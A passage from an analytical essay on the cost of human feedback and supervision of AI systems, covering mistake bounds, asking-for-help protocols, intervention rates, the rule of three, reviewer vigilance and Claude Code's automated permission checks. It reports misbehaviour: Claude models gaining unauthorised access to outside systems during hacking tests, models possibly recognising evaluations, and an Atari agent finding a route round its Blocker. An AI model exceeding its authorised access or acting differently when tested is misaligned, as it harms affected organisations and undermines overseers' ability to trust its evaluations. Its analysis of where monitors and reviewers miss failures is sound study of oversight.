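Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor and don't expect it to continue. The factor of 88 can hardly apply to the whole market. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and growth at that rate would mean it had only about $10 million in 2023. The factor looks high even for Mercor. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $1 million at the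 end of 2023 and $34.6 million a year later.

Two smaller cases in the same article show how much the total cost depends on the price of an answer. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. For SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, it used $360 of computing and 600 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would cost $100 if a person produced it.

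| Model | Computing | Examples at $100 each | Ratio | Price at which data and computing cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | $14 million | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | $60,000 | 167 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per example, data would still cost about three times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. This is a fair reply to doubts about the exact price, but the $100 estimate assumes that a person produces each example, and the developers may have obtained many of theirs from other models or existing collections. The ratios are therefore based on the cost of replacing the data with human work, which may be much more than anyone paid.

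*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the text used to train 64 language models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. The estimate covers the books, articles and code in the models' training data, and has little to do with the cost of feedback.

The market has grown much larger since 2024. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If two-thirds went to contractors, they received about $410 million, enough for four million hours at $100 an hour. Sacra estimates that by the end of October Mercor's customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates that the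 annual rate in April was $1.1 billion at Handshake and about $350 million at Prolific, both competitors of Mercor.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the general models on which others build, and the remaining 9%, about $55 million, came from other customers. This split is consistent with a few developers paying for answers that many customers share. According to 茄子's summary of The Information's reporting, Mercor forecasts that the makers of foundation models will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more evaluation and training to start-ups and large companies. If this forecast is right, more of the spending will go on standards that only one firm uses.

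### How much of the money buys alignment

Most of this spending may have little to do with alignment. Developers hire lawyers, physicists and programmers largely because they want models that can do those people's work. In a guide described by EconoTimes, Mercor reports training an open model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. That is a gain in capability, and the figures don't measure whether the model got better at doing what users want on tasks it could already do.

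Each major developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data, according to *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), which cites a TIME investigation. At $7.81 each, that would buy 128 million comparisons a year, about 90 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. That looks like too much spending for simple comparisons alone, so much of the money probably goes to longer tasks, such as writing ideal replies, writing scoring criteria and building practice environments.

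One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether a model that could carry out any request it understood would still need the answer. Such a model would still need to learn whether a client prefers a small tax saving to a lower risk of an audit, but it would not need a demonstration of how to calculate the tax bill. Developers can also separate some whole projects, such as collecting comparisons about harmful requests or paying people to provoke dangerous behaviour.

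Many answers both teach the model a subject and show it what people want. When an attorney writes criteria for a good contract, some cover the law and others cover the risks clients care about. A single preference between two contracts can reflect both, so no accounting rule can divide the attorney's fee between them. An experiment could separate them in part by putting the criteria in the instructions of a model that hasn't been trained on them. If the model follows the criteria, it already has the ability, and training on them would mainly change what it does by default.

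The ratio of 3.1 is therefore not the cost of alignment relative to computing. If a tenth of the labelling revenue paid for answers about what people want, the ratio for alignment would be 0.31. Neither the vendors' revenue figures nor the advertised wages show the true share, so the developer's spending on alignment remains uncertain. But a firm's experts have to explain its standards to the model whatever the spending is called, so the objection gives no reason to think that a firm can teach those standards cheaply.

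### Why efficiency may raise spending

A method that needs a tenth as many answers may cut spending by less than nine-tenths, because cheaper learning makes it worthwhile to learn more. In the example with 100 million orders, the company bought about 34,500 answers. If each answer taught the assistant as much as ten did before, buying 16,000 would give the lowest total cost, counting both answers and mistakes. Spending on answers would fall by 54% instead of 90%, and the company would use the rest of the gain to reduce mistakes.

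Total spending rises only if the company takes on new questions that it could not afford before. Suppose it buys 200,000 ordinary comparisons for $1.56 million, leaving aside fixed costs. It also wants an assistant that reviews contracts, but each comparison by an attorney costs $250 (20 minutes at $400 an hour, with the same mark-up and discards as before). The company would have to spend $50 million on 200,000 of these, so it doesn't build the assistant. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the ordinary comparisons cost $156,000 and the contract comparisons cost $5 million. If the company now buys both, its spending more than triples.

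Interconnects observed that by 2024 the best models were more reliable than people at writing replies to all but the most specialised instructions, so demand for that kind of human data was shrinking. Developers moved on to harder tasks, for which vendors could charge more. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up Otherside AI, told Goldman that his company had gone from accepting middle-school-level data to needing experts within a couple of years. Spending on people rose over the same period, even though machine labels became very cheap.

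This pattern doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because there were also more developers, with more money, who wanted more capable models. Testing the explanation would require comparing the cost of reaching the same standard on the same task in different years, and developers do not seem to publish such figures.

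## Whether a system that learns fast needs less supervision

A company that has paid for people's answers would also like to stop paying people to watch the system. One argument says that it soon can, because a system that quickly becomes near-optimal leaves its supervisors little to do. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner makes few mistakes in total.
2. The work people do is proportional to the number of mistakes.
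3. Later tasks resemble earlier ones.
4. People recognise a mistake when they see one.

People's preferences can change, making what a system has learned useless even if its tasks stay the same, and some mistakes look like good work. Even if preferences stayed fixed and people spotted every mistake, it would still be unclear whether a system that learns fast makes few mistakes, and whether few mistakes would mean little work for its supervisors.

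### A limit on the total number of mistakes

Amin and colleagues provide the best support for the first premise. In their protocol, the person corrects every policy whose regret exceeds ε. The agent does not choose the tasks, and the proof holds even if an adversary picks them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

As before, the person's reward is a weighted sum of d features, with weights between −1 and 1, plus a known reward for each task. The absolute values of an option's features add up to at most 1. The agent maintains an ellipsoid (an ellipse if there are two weights) containing all the weights that could still be correct. For each task, it picks the option that would be best if the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid were correct.

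Suppose the workshop assistant picks one order and the owner demonstrates another. Under the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid, her order is no better than the assistant's, but under her true weights it is better by more than ε. Her true weights therefore favour her order more than the central weights do, so the assistant can discard the half of the ellipsoid whose weights favour it less. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and uses the weights at the new centre.

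The number of mistakes is limited because the ellipsoid can't shrink forever. It starts as a ball of radius √d, which is just large enough to contain every possible set of weights. Each mistake multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), so with ten weights the volume shrinks by at least 4.4% per mistake.

The agent also never discards weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The features of two options differ by at most 2 in total, so errors of ε/2 change the comparison between them by at most ε, and the mistake cost more than that. The ellipsoid therefore always contains a ball of radius ε/4. (The radius is ε/4 because the true weights may lie in a corner of the allowed range.)

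The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the ellipsoid can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. With ten weights and ε at 0.1, that is about 10²¹. The natural logarithm of this factor, divided by the 1/(2(d+1)) that each mistake uses up, gives the limit on the number of mistakes, M:

$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

| Weights (d) | Tolerance (ε) | Most mistakes the algorithm can make | Mistakes that no method can avoid in the worst case |
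|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | about 8 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,570 | about 17 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,000 | about 83 |

Making the tolerance ten times as strict adds about 500 mistakes to the limit, while using ten times as many weights multiplies it by more than 100. The last column is roughly (d/4) log₂(1/ε), the number of mistakes an adversary can force by asking about one weight at a time and setting the known reward so that the agent must guess which half of the remaining range contains the weight. The wide gap between the columns suggests that the algorithm's limit may be very pessimistic.

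These figures assume that each demonstration shows the person's whole policy for the task. If she shows only a single run, chance affects what happens, so the agent has to average over a batch of mistakes before it updates the ellipsoid. She also has to start her run from the situation in which the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never get there. The limit then grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 100, compared with 1.5 for complete demonstrations.

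The proof also assumes that every correction is right. If the owner demonstrates a worse order by accident, the assistant may discard her true weights, and the algorithm has no step designed to recover them. Real corrections are often poor. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and took over when they thought a robot was failing or making too little progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as soft guidance, which tolerates errors better than cutting an ellipsoid in half, but the mistake limit doesn't apply to this method.

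### Why the checks continue

The limit on mistakes also limits how many corrections the person has to make, but not how many policies they have to check, because they must examine every one, good or bad.

Suppose the owner needs 20 seconds to check an order and five minutes to correct one, and the assistant has ten weights to learn with ε at 0.1. She spends at most 89 hours on corrections, however many orders the assistant handles. Checking takes her 56 hours for 10,000 orders and 5,556 hours for a million. If a better algorithm made only eight mistakes in the million orders, she would save up to 88 hours of corrections but still spend 5,556 hours checking. Her work is roughly proportional to the number of orders, so the second premise is false here.

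Amin and colleagues note that the person can stop checking once the agent has identified her reward function. They prove that if no possible task could make the agent err again, its estimate of that function, the centre of its ellipsoid, has every weight within ε of the true one.

The proof constructs a task that would expose any remaining error. Suppose the agent's estimate of one feature's weight is off by more than ε. The task offers two options, one with that feature and one with no features, and the task's known reward cancels the estimated weight. The options look equally good to the agent, but one is worse by more than ε, and the agent may choose it.

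But someone has to set that task. Suppose the owner's weight for paying deposits is −0.8, while the assistant's estimate is −0.2. If no supplier asks for a deposit for two years, the assistant can handle every order perfectly without correcting its estimate. Then a supplier offers a discount worth 0.5 in return for a deposit. The assistant accepts because it expects a gain of 0.3, but the owner loses 0.3.

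An agent that could invent its own tasks would find this weight by the binary search described earlier, but an assistant that takes orders as they come can't run that search because it can't make a supplier ask for a deposit. The owner can't tell from the assistant's record when to stop checking either, since it could go two years without a mistake and still be wrong about deposits. The total number of mistakes is limited, but the next one could still come after a million good orders.

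The assistant could use its uncertainty to save her some checks. If an order is near-optimal under every set of weights in the ellipsoid, and the proof's assumptions hold, she needn't look at it. But the proof doesn't limit how many orders would fail this test. The ellipsoid shrinks only after mistakes, so the assistant could keep asking about similar orders and learn nothing each time she approved one.

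### Letting the system ask for help

Other protocols let the agent decide when to involve a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse this approach when mistakes can be catastrophes, which they define as irreparable harms, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. Trial and error is unsuitable here because the agent would have to cause a catastrophe to learn to avoid it.

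At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus its own. Nobody checks the actions it takes without asking, so the only human work is answering its requests.

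An agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is likely to cause a catastrophe if what it learns in one situation doesn't apply to others. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in any other, and a wrong action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. After about 450,000 wrong actions, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero does this badly as the run gets longer.

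They then add two assumptions that rule out this case. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The other, which they call local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations:

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. If the agent uses advice from a nearby situation x′, this adds little risk.

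The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions by asking the mentor at random moments. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. Learning reduces the number of wrong actions, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one can do. As the run gets longer, the regret and the rate of asking fall to zero.

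The follow-up paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them. The follow-up also reduces the number of requests needed to avoid catastrophe from order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The table uses the lower order to show the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, ignoring constants.

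| Dimensions (n) | One million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The system asks less often as the run goes on, but the total number of requests keeps growing. With ten dimensions, the run has to be about four million times as long for the rate of requests to halve. A system designed for situations with a simpler structure might ask much less, but this theorem gives little reason to expect that a system that handles complicated work will need only light supervision.

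The agent is guaranteed only to be almost as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a mentor whose preferences drift.

The agent must also be able to tell which situations are similar. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. The workshop assistant faces the same problem with two contracts that differ only in a sentence committing the owner to a large minimum order. If it measures similarity by how many words the contracts share, it will accept the second contract without asking, and under this protocol nobody would check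 that decision.

### Why rare mistakes make supervision expensive

An early experiment measured how much human time it takes to train an automatic supervisor. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. They then trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

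| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, at the top right of the screen, that the Blocker didn't stop. The team spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

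The Pong agent never became safe enough to do without the Blocker. After mastering the game, it still attempted the forbidden move in about 1% of episodes. The attempts stopped only when the team turned off both further learning and the randomness in the agent's choices. Saunders and colleagues attribute the continued attempts to forgetting, since a network that no longer encounters catastrophes gradually loses what it learned about them. The ellipsoid algorithm has a finite limit on mistakes partly because it retains every correction. A neural network that keeps training may have no such limit, in which case the first premise also fails.

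They also give a formula for the human time, C, needed to train a Blocker:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic action. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166. Their product is about 4.4 hours of human time, or a little over two minutes for each catastrophic action.

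Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent this careful, collecting each useful example would have taken 22 hours, and collecting all 120 would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock. At $50 an hour, teaching the same simple rule would have cost $133,000 instead of about $220.

Saunders and colleagues point out that a more efficient learner sometimes needs more human supervision, because it soon stops making the mistakes needed to train the Blocker. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or training agents in simulation to do this. But more efficient learning helps when catastrophes are hard to reach, as in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with dangerous ledges. Watching those frames would take a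 person at least a year.

The agents and networks in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and a modern model could probably learn the Pong rule from one sentence. That would reduce N_cat, but not the waiting time for each example when people have to find rare mistakes by watching ordinary behaviour.

### Intervention rates in robots

More recent robot studies report an intervention rate, usually the share of time that a person is in control, and it often falls quickly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer and assembling a car dashboard while an operator watched each robot and corrected it with a 3D mouse. On most tasks, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The intervention rate fell to zero on the tasks for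 which the paper plots it over time.

The fall in the intervention rate depended on how the robot used the corrections. A second method received about as many corrections but only imitated them, while the first also practised with an automatic signal of success. The second method succeeded in about 50% of trials on average, and its intervention rate didn't fall consistently. The robot also needed the corrections. With ten times as many initial demonstrations but no corrections during training, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard.

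The operator still has to watch the robot when the intervention rate is zero. The rate also depends partly on the operator's decisions. These operators corrected the robot often at first and deliberately stepped in less as it improved.

In *MEREQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function from human interventions. Their method starts from a policy that already does the task and infers only how the person's reward differs from the one behind that policy. In a driving simulation, people wanted the car to keep to the right-hand lane. The method needed 654 time steps of human control to bring the intervention rate below 5%. Inferring the whole reward took 1,270 steps from the same starting policy and 2,482 from scratch. For a robot arm that had to push a bottle at a point near the bottle's base, the figures were 423, 564 and 879, in the same order. Each result is an average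 of only three trials.

This method also learns from the times the person does nothing. It treats most of the behaviour before an intervention as good enough because the person let it pass. That inference is reasonable only if the person was watching, so someone who looked away to save time would give the robot false approval.

The time a person spends controlling a robot can fall much faster than the time they spend supervising it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average intervention rate of 32.3% on five tasks, down from 47.1% with the 2024 method, and an average training time of 63.0 minutes, down from 80.7. If those rates apply to the whole training time, hands-on work fell by 46%, from about 38 minutes to 20, while supervision time fell by only 22%. Difficult tasks also need help for longer. In *Res-HIL* (2026),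 interventions tailed off as a robot learned an easy peg-in-hole task but continued for longer on a hard version.

People can watch the robot less only if something else detects when it needs help. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect unproductive behaviour and steer the robot back on course, which cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a detector that compares a robot's progress with successful human demonstrations and calls an operator when the two differ too much. This resembles the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, but the detector compares the whole attempt so far.

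The detector let operators look after several robots without watching each one. Over three rounds of use, with retraining in between, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system that required constant monitoring. In the first round, the new system needed more intervention than the old one. With three robots running at once, the team collected more than twice as much human correction as with one robot in the same time, so operators spent less of their time waiting for something to go wrong.

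The detector's accuracy was nearly 95% on average over four tasks, counting missed failures and false alarms equally. In one comparison, though, it caught 98% of failures at pouring marbles into a bowl but only 78% of failures at hanging a mug on a holder. Yu and colleagues also describe a case where it raised the alarm well after the robot had gone wrong. Someone still had to put the marbles back when a robot knocked over the cup.

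## Checking a system that is seldom wrong

The workshop owner could stop reading every order if she had good evidence that the assistant's mistakes were rare enough. The obvious evidence is its record. Suppose she checks 300 random orders and finds no mistakes.

### The rule of three

If a share p of orders are mistakes and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is

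$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

She found no mistakes in 300 checks, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, she would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n checks with no mistakes is about 3/n. The table assumes 20 seconds per check, as before, and a wage of $50 an hour.

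| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.7 | $83 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 167 | $8,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 16,700 | $833,000 |

An assistant can meet the standard and still fail the test. If it makes one mistake in 20,000 orders, its error rate is half what a standard of one in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 checks without a mistake. If the checks find one mistake, the owner needs about 47,400 in total, with no second mistake, to show with the same confidence that the assistant meets the standard. To have a 95% chance of getting through 30,000 checks without a mistake, the assistant can make no more than about one mistake in 585,000 orders.

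The rule applies only to the kind of orders she sampled and the version of the assistant that placed them. She can't tell from a clean record how the assistant would handle situations that never came up, such as the request for a deposit in the earlier example. A new version of the underlying model could behave differently, so strictly she should restart the count from zero when the model changes.

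### Low average regret and rare disasters

A bound on the failure rate gives a bound on average regret only if there is a limit to what one mistake can cost. Let ε be the regret the owner tolerates on an order and L the largest possible loss. After n clean checks, she can be 95% confident that

$$\text{average regret} \le \epsilon + \frac{3}{n}L$$

Suppose she tolerates a loss of $1 per order, and the worst order the assistant could place would commit her to $50,000 of parts she can't use. After 300 clean checks, the average loss could still be as high as $501 per order. Reducing the second term from $500 to $1 takes 150,000 clean checks.

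A low average loss can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose one assistant wastes 50 cents on every order and another is perfect except for one order in 100,000, on which it loses $50,000. Both lose an average of 50 cents per order. If the owner checks 1,000 orders from each, she will see the first assistant's waste at once, but there is a 99% chance that the second will look flawless. Over a million orders each would lose about $500,000, but the second would lose it in about ten losses of $50,000, any of which might close the workshop. The flattering email described earlier escaped notice for the same reason.

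Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for rare, severe failures. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident, from seven months earlier.

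Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At 20 seconds per transcript, people would have needed about 51,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts and 2.7 million hours to read them all.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but that rate would be a poor predictor of the risk in the next test. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they were not independent. The rate was much higher where that configuration error occurred and close to zero elsewhere.

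### Alignment tests with a few questions

Random checks are slow because each one reveals little about other orders. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study whether a short exam, like a driving test, could replace random checks. An agent passes only if its regret is at most ε from every situation it could start in, which is a stricter standard than low average regret.

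Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 orders, each a choice between a faster option and a cheaper one, with equally polite emails. The cheaper option is better if the ratio of the saving weight to the speed weight exceeds that order's threshold. The owner's ratio is 0.6, and the closest thresholds on either side are 0.58 and 0.63. If the assistant picks the cheaper option in the order with the 0.58 threshold and the faster one in the order with the 0.63 threshold, its own ratio must lie between the two. These two checks prove that it will choose correctly in all 1,000 orders, whereas 1,000 random checks without an error would still allow a failure rate of 0.3% by the rule of three.

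Brown and colleagues do the same with any number of features. Each pair of a best action and a worse one gives a condition that rules out reward weights favouring the worse action. Most of these conditions follow from others, and a standard optimisation method finds the few that don't. In a small grid world where a robot has to reach a goal without falling into water, two questions were enough: whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering about, and whether it preferred wandering about to falling into the water.

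They also prove that two tests can be enough to check an agent for every environment with the same situations and rewards, if the tester can design the environments and see the agent's whole policy in each. The earlier example of 1,000 suppliers shows why. The owner knows what each supplier is worth to her, so she can charge slightly less than that on one sheet and slightly more on another. An assistant that keeps every supplier on the first sheet and drops every supplier on the second must value each of them almost exactly as she does. Testing the assistant takes only two sheets, though they still contain 2,000 marks, while learning her values took seven because the assistant had to search for them.

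The owner can write such an exam only if she knows her reward function. When she can't state it, Brown and colleagues first infer it from comparisons and then turn the most useful comparisons into an exam. In a driving simulation with an artificial tester, one exam of six questions, taken from 100 comparisons, classified every agent correctly. In a pilot study with human answers, accuracy was 72%.

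Language models break the assumptions that make these exams so short:

- The agent's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can supply the features and that an approximate list may still produce a useful test. But a test can't detect a concern that its features leave out, such as the owner's dislike of suppliers who pay their staff late.
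- The agent must always choose what is best under one fixed reward function. A language model samples its replies at random and may respond differently to a reworded request, so two correct answers don't determine the next thousand. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification is impossible for a tester who can only watch actions, because the agent might act differently the next time.
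- The agent must behave in the exam as it does at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Developers can still use the idea to choose better checks by testing close decisions and unusual situations instead of more routine orders, though a system that passes could still be wrong.

### Whether people notice rare errors

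The rule of three also assumes that the person checking recognises every failure, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

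People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Help from a machine can also make people less watchful. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer that usually alerted them when they had to act. When it failed to give an alert, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer.

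People did much worse in a recent experiment with an AI agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

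An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had stopped, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated.

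The rule of three gives a weaker bound when reviewers miss failures. If a reviewer notices a share s of failures, n clean checks show only that the failure rate is below 3/(sn). A reviewer who notices 13.6% of failures needs about 220,000 clean checks, instead of 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. A company can estimate s as the vendor did, by planting known failures among the work its reviewers check.

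### When approval does not show correctness

Planted failures measure attention only to errors that someone knows how to recognise. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about errors that even careful reviewers would miss. It examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later, more powerful AI systems safe. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of laboratory tests implies about how a model will behave in use.

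On such tasks, training a system to win approval can leave it with errors that reviewers mostly cannot recognise. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 reports, and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training on their verdicts removes 89 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The system now makes only 11 errors, but reviewers can recognise just one of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 90% to 9%, although they are as careful as before.

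Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

Having a lot of evidence may not help either. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 20%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. A reviewer could correctly approve each paper and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

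This argument is weaker for most ordinary work, as Bowkis and colleagues recognise, because later results expose mistakes that reviewers missed. If the assistant orders the wrong bolts, the workshop owner will find out when they don't fit. Approval is least reliable where the consequences come late, are hard to trace or can't be undone. They think the safety of a very powerful AI system is such a case. They suggest breaking hard judgements into easier ones, or training systems on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over. Neither method yet deals well with shared errors.

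### How people supervise AI agents now

Supervision of programming agents has moved away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work it does before stopping or handing back to the user.)

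Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The higher interruption rate supports this interpretation, since users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But the rate reflects only problems that users noticed. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

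When customers built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample of almost a million.

By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they seem to judge more actively when a question is less frequent and matters more.

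In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. It blocks risky actions and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The automated check is itself seldom wrong, but it let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

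AI companies also still rely on people. Google DeepMind reported in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code. That figure measures how often people took part, not how many errors they caught.

The evaluation organisation METR has examined how well a developer can establish that its own models are safe. Anthropic concluded in its risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, which they gave less weight. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling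 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

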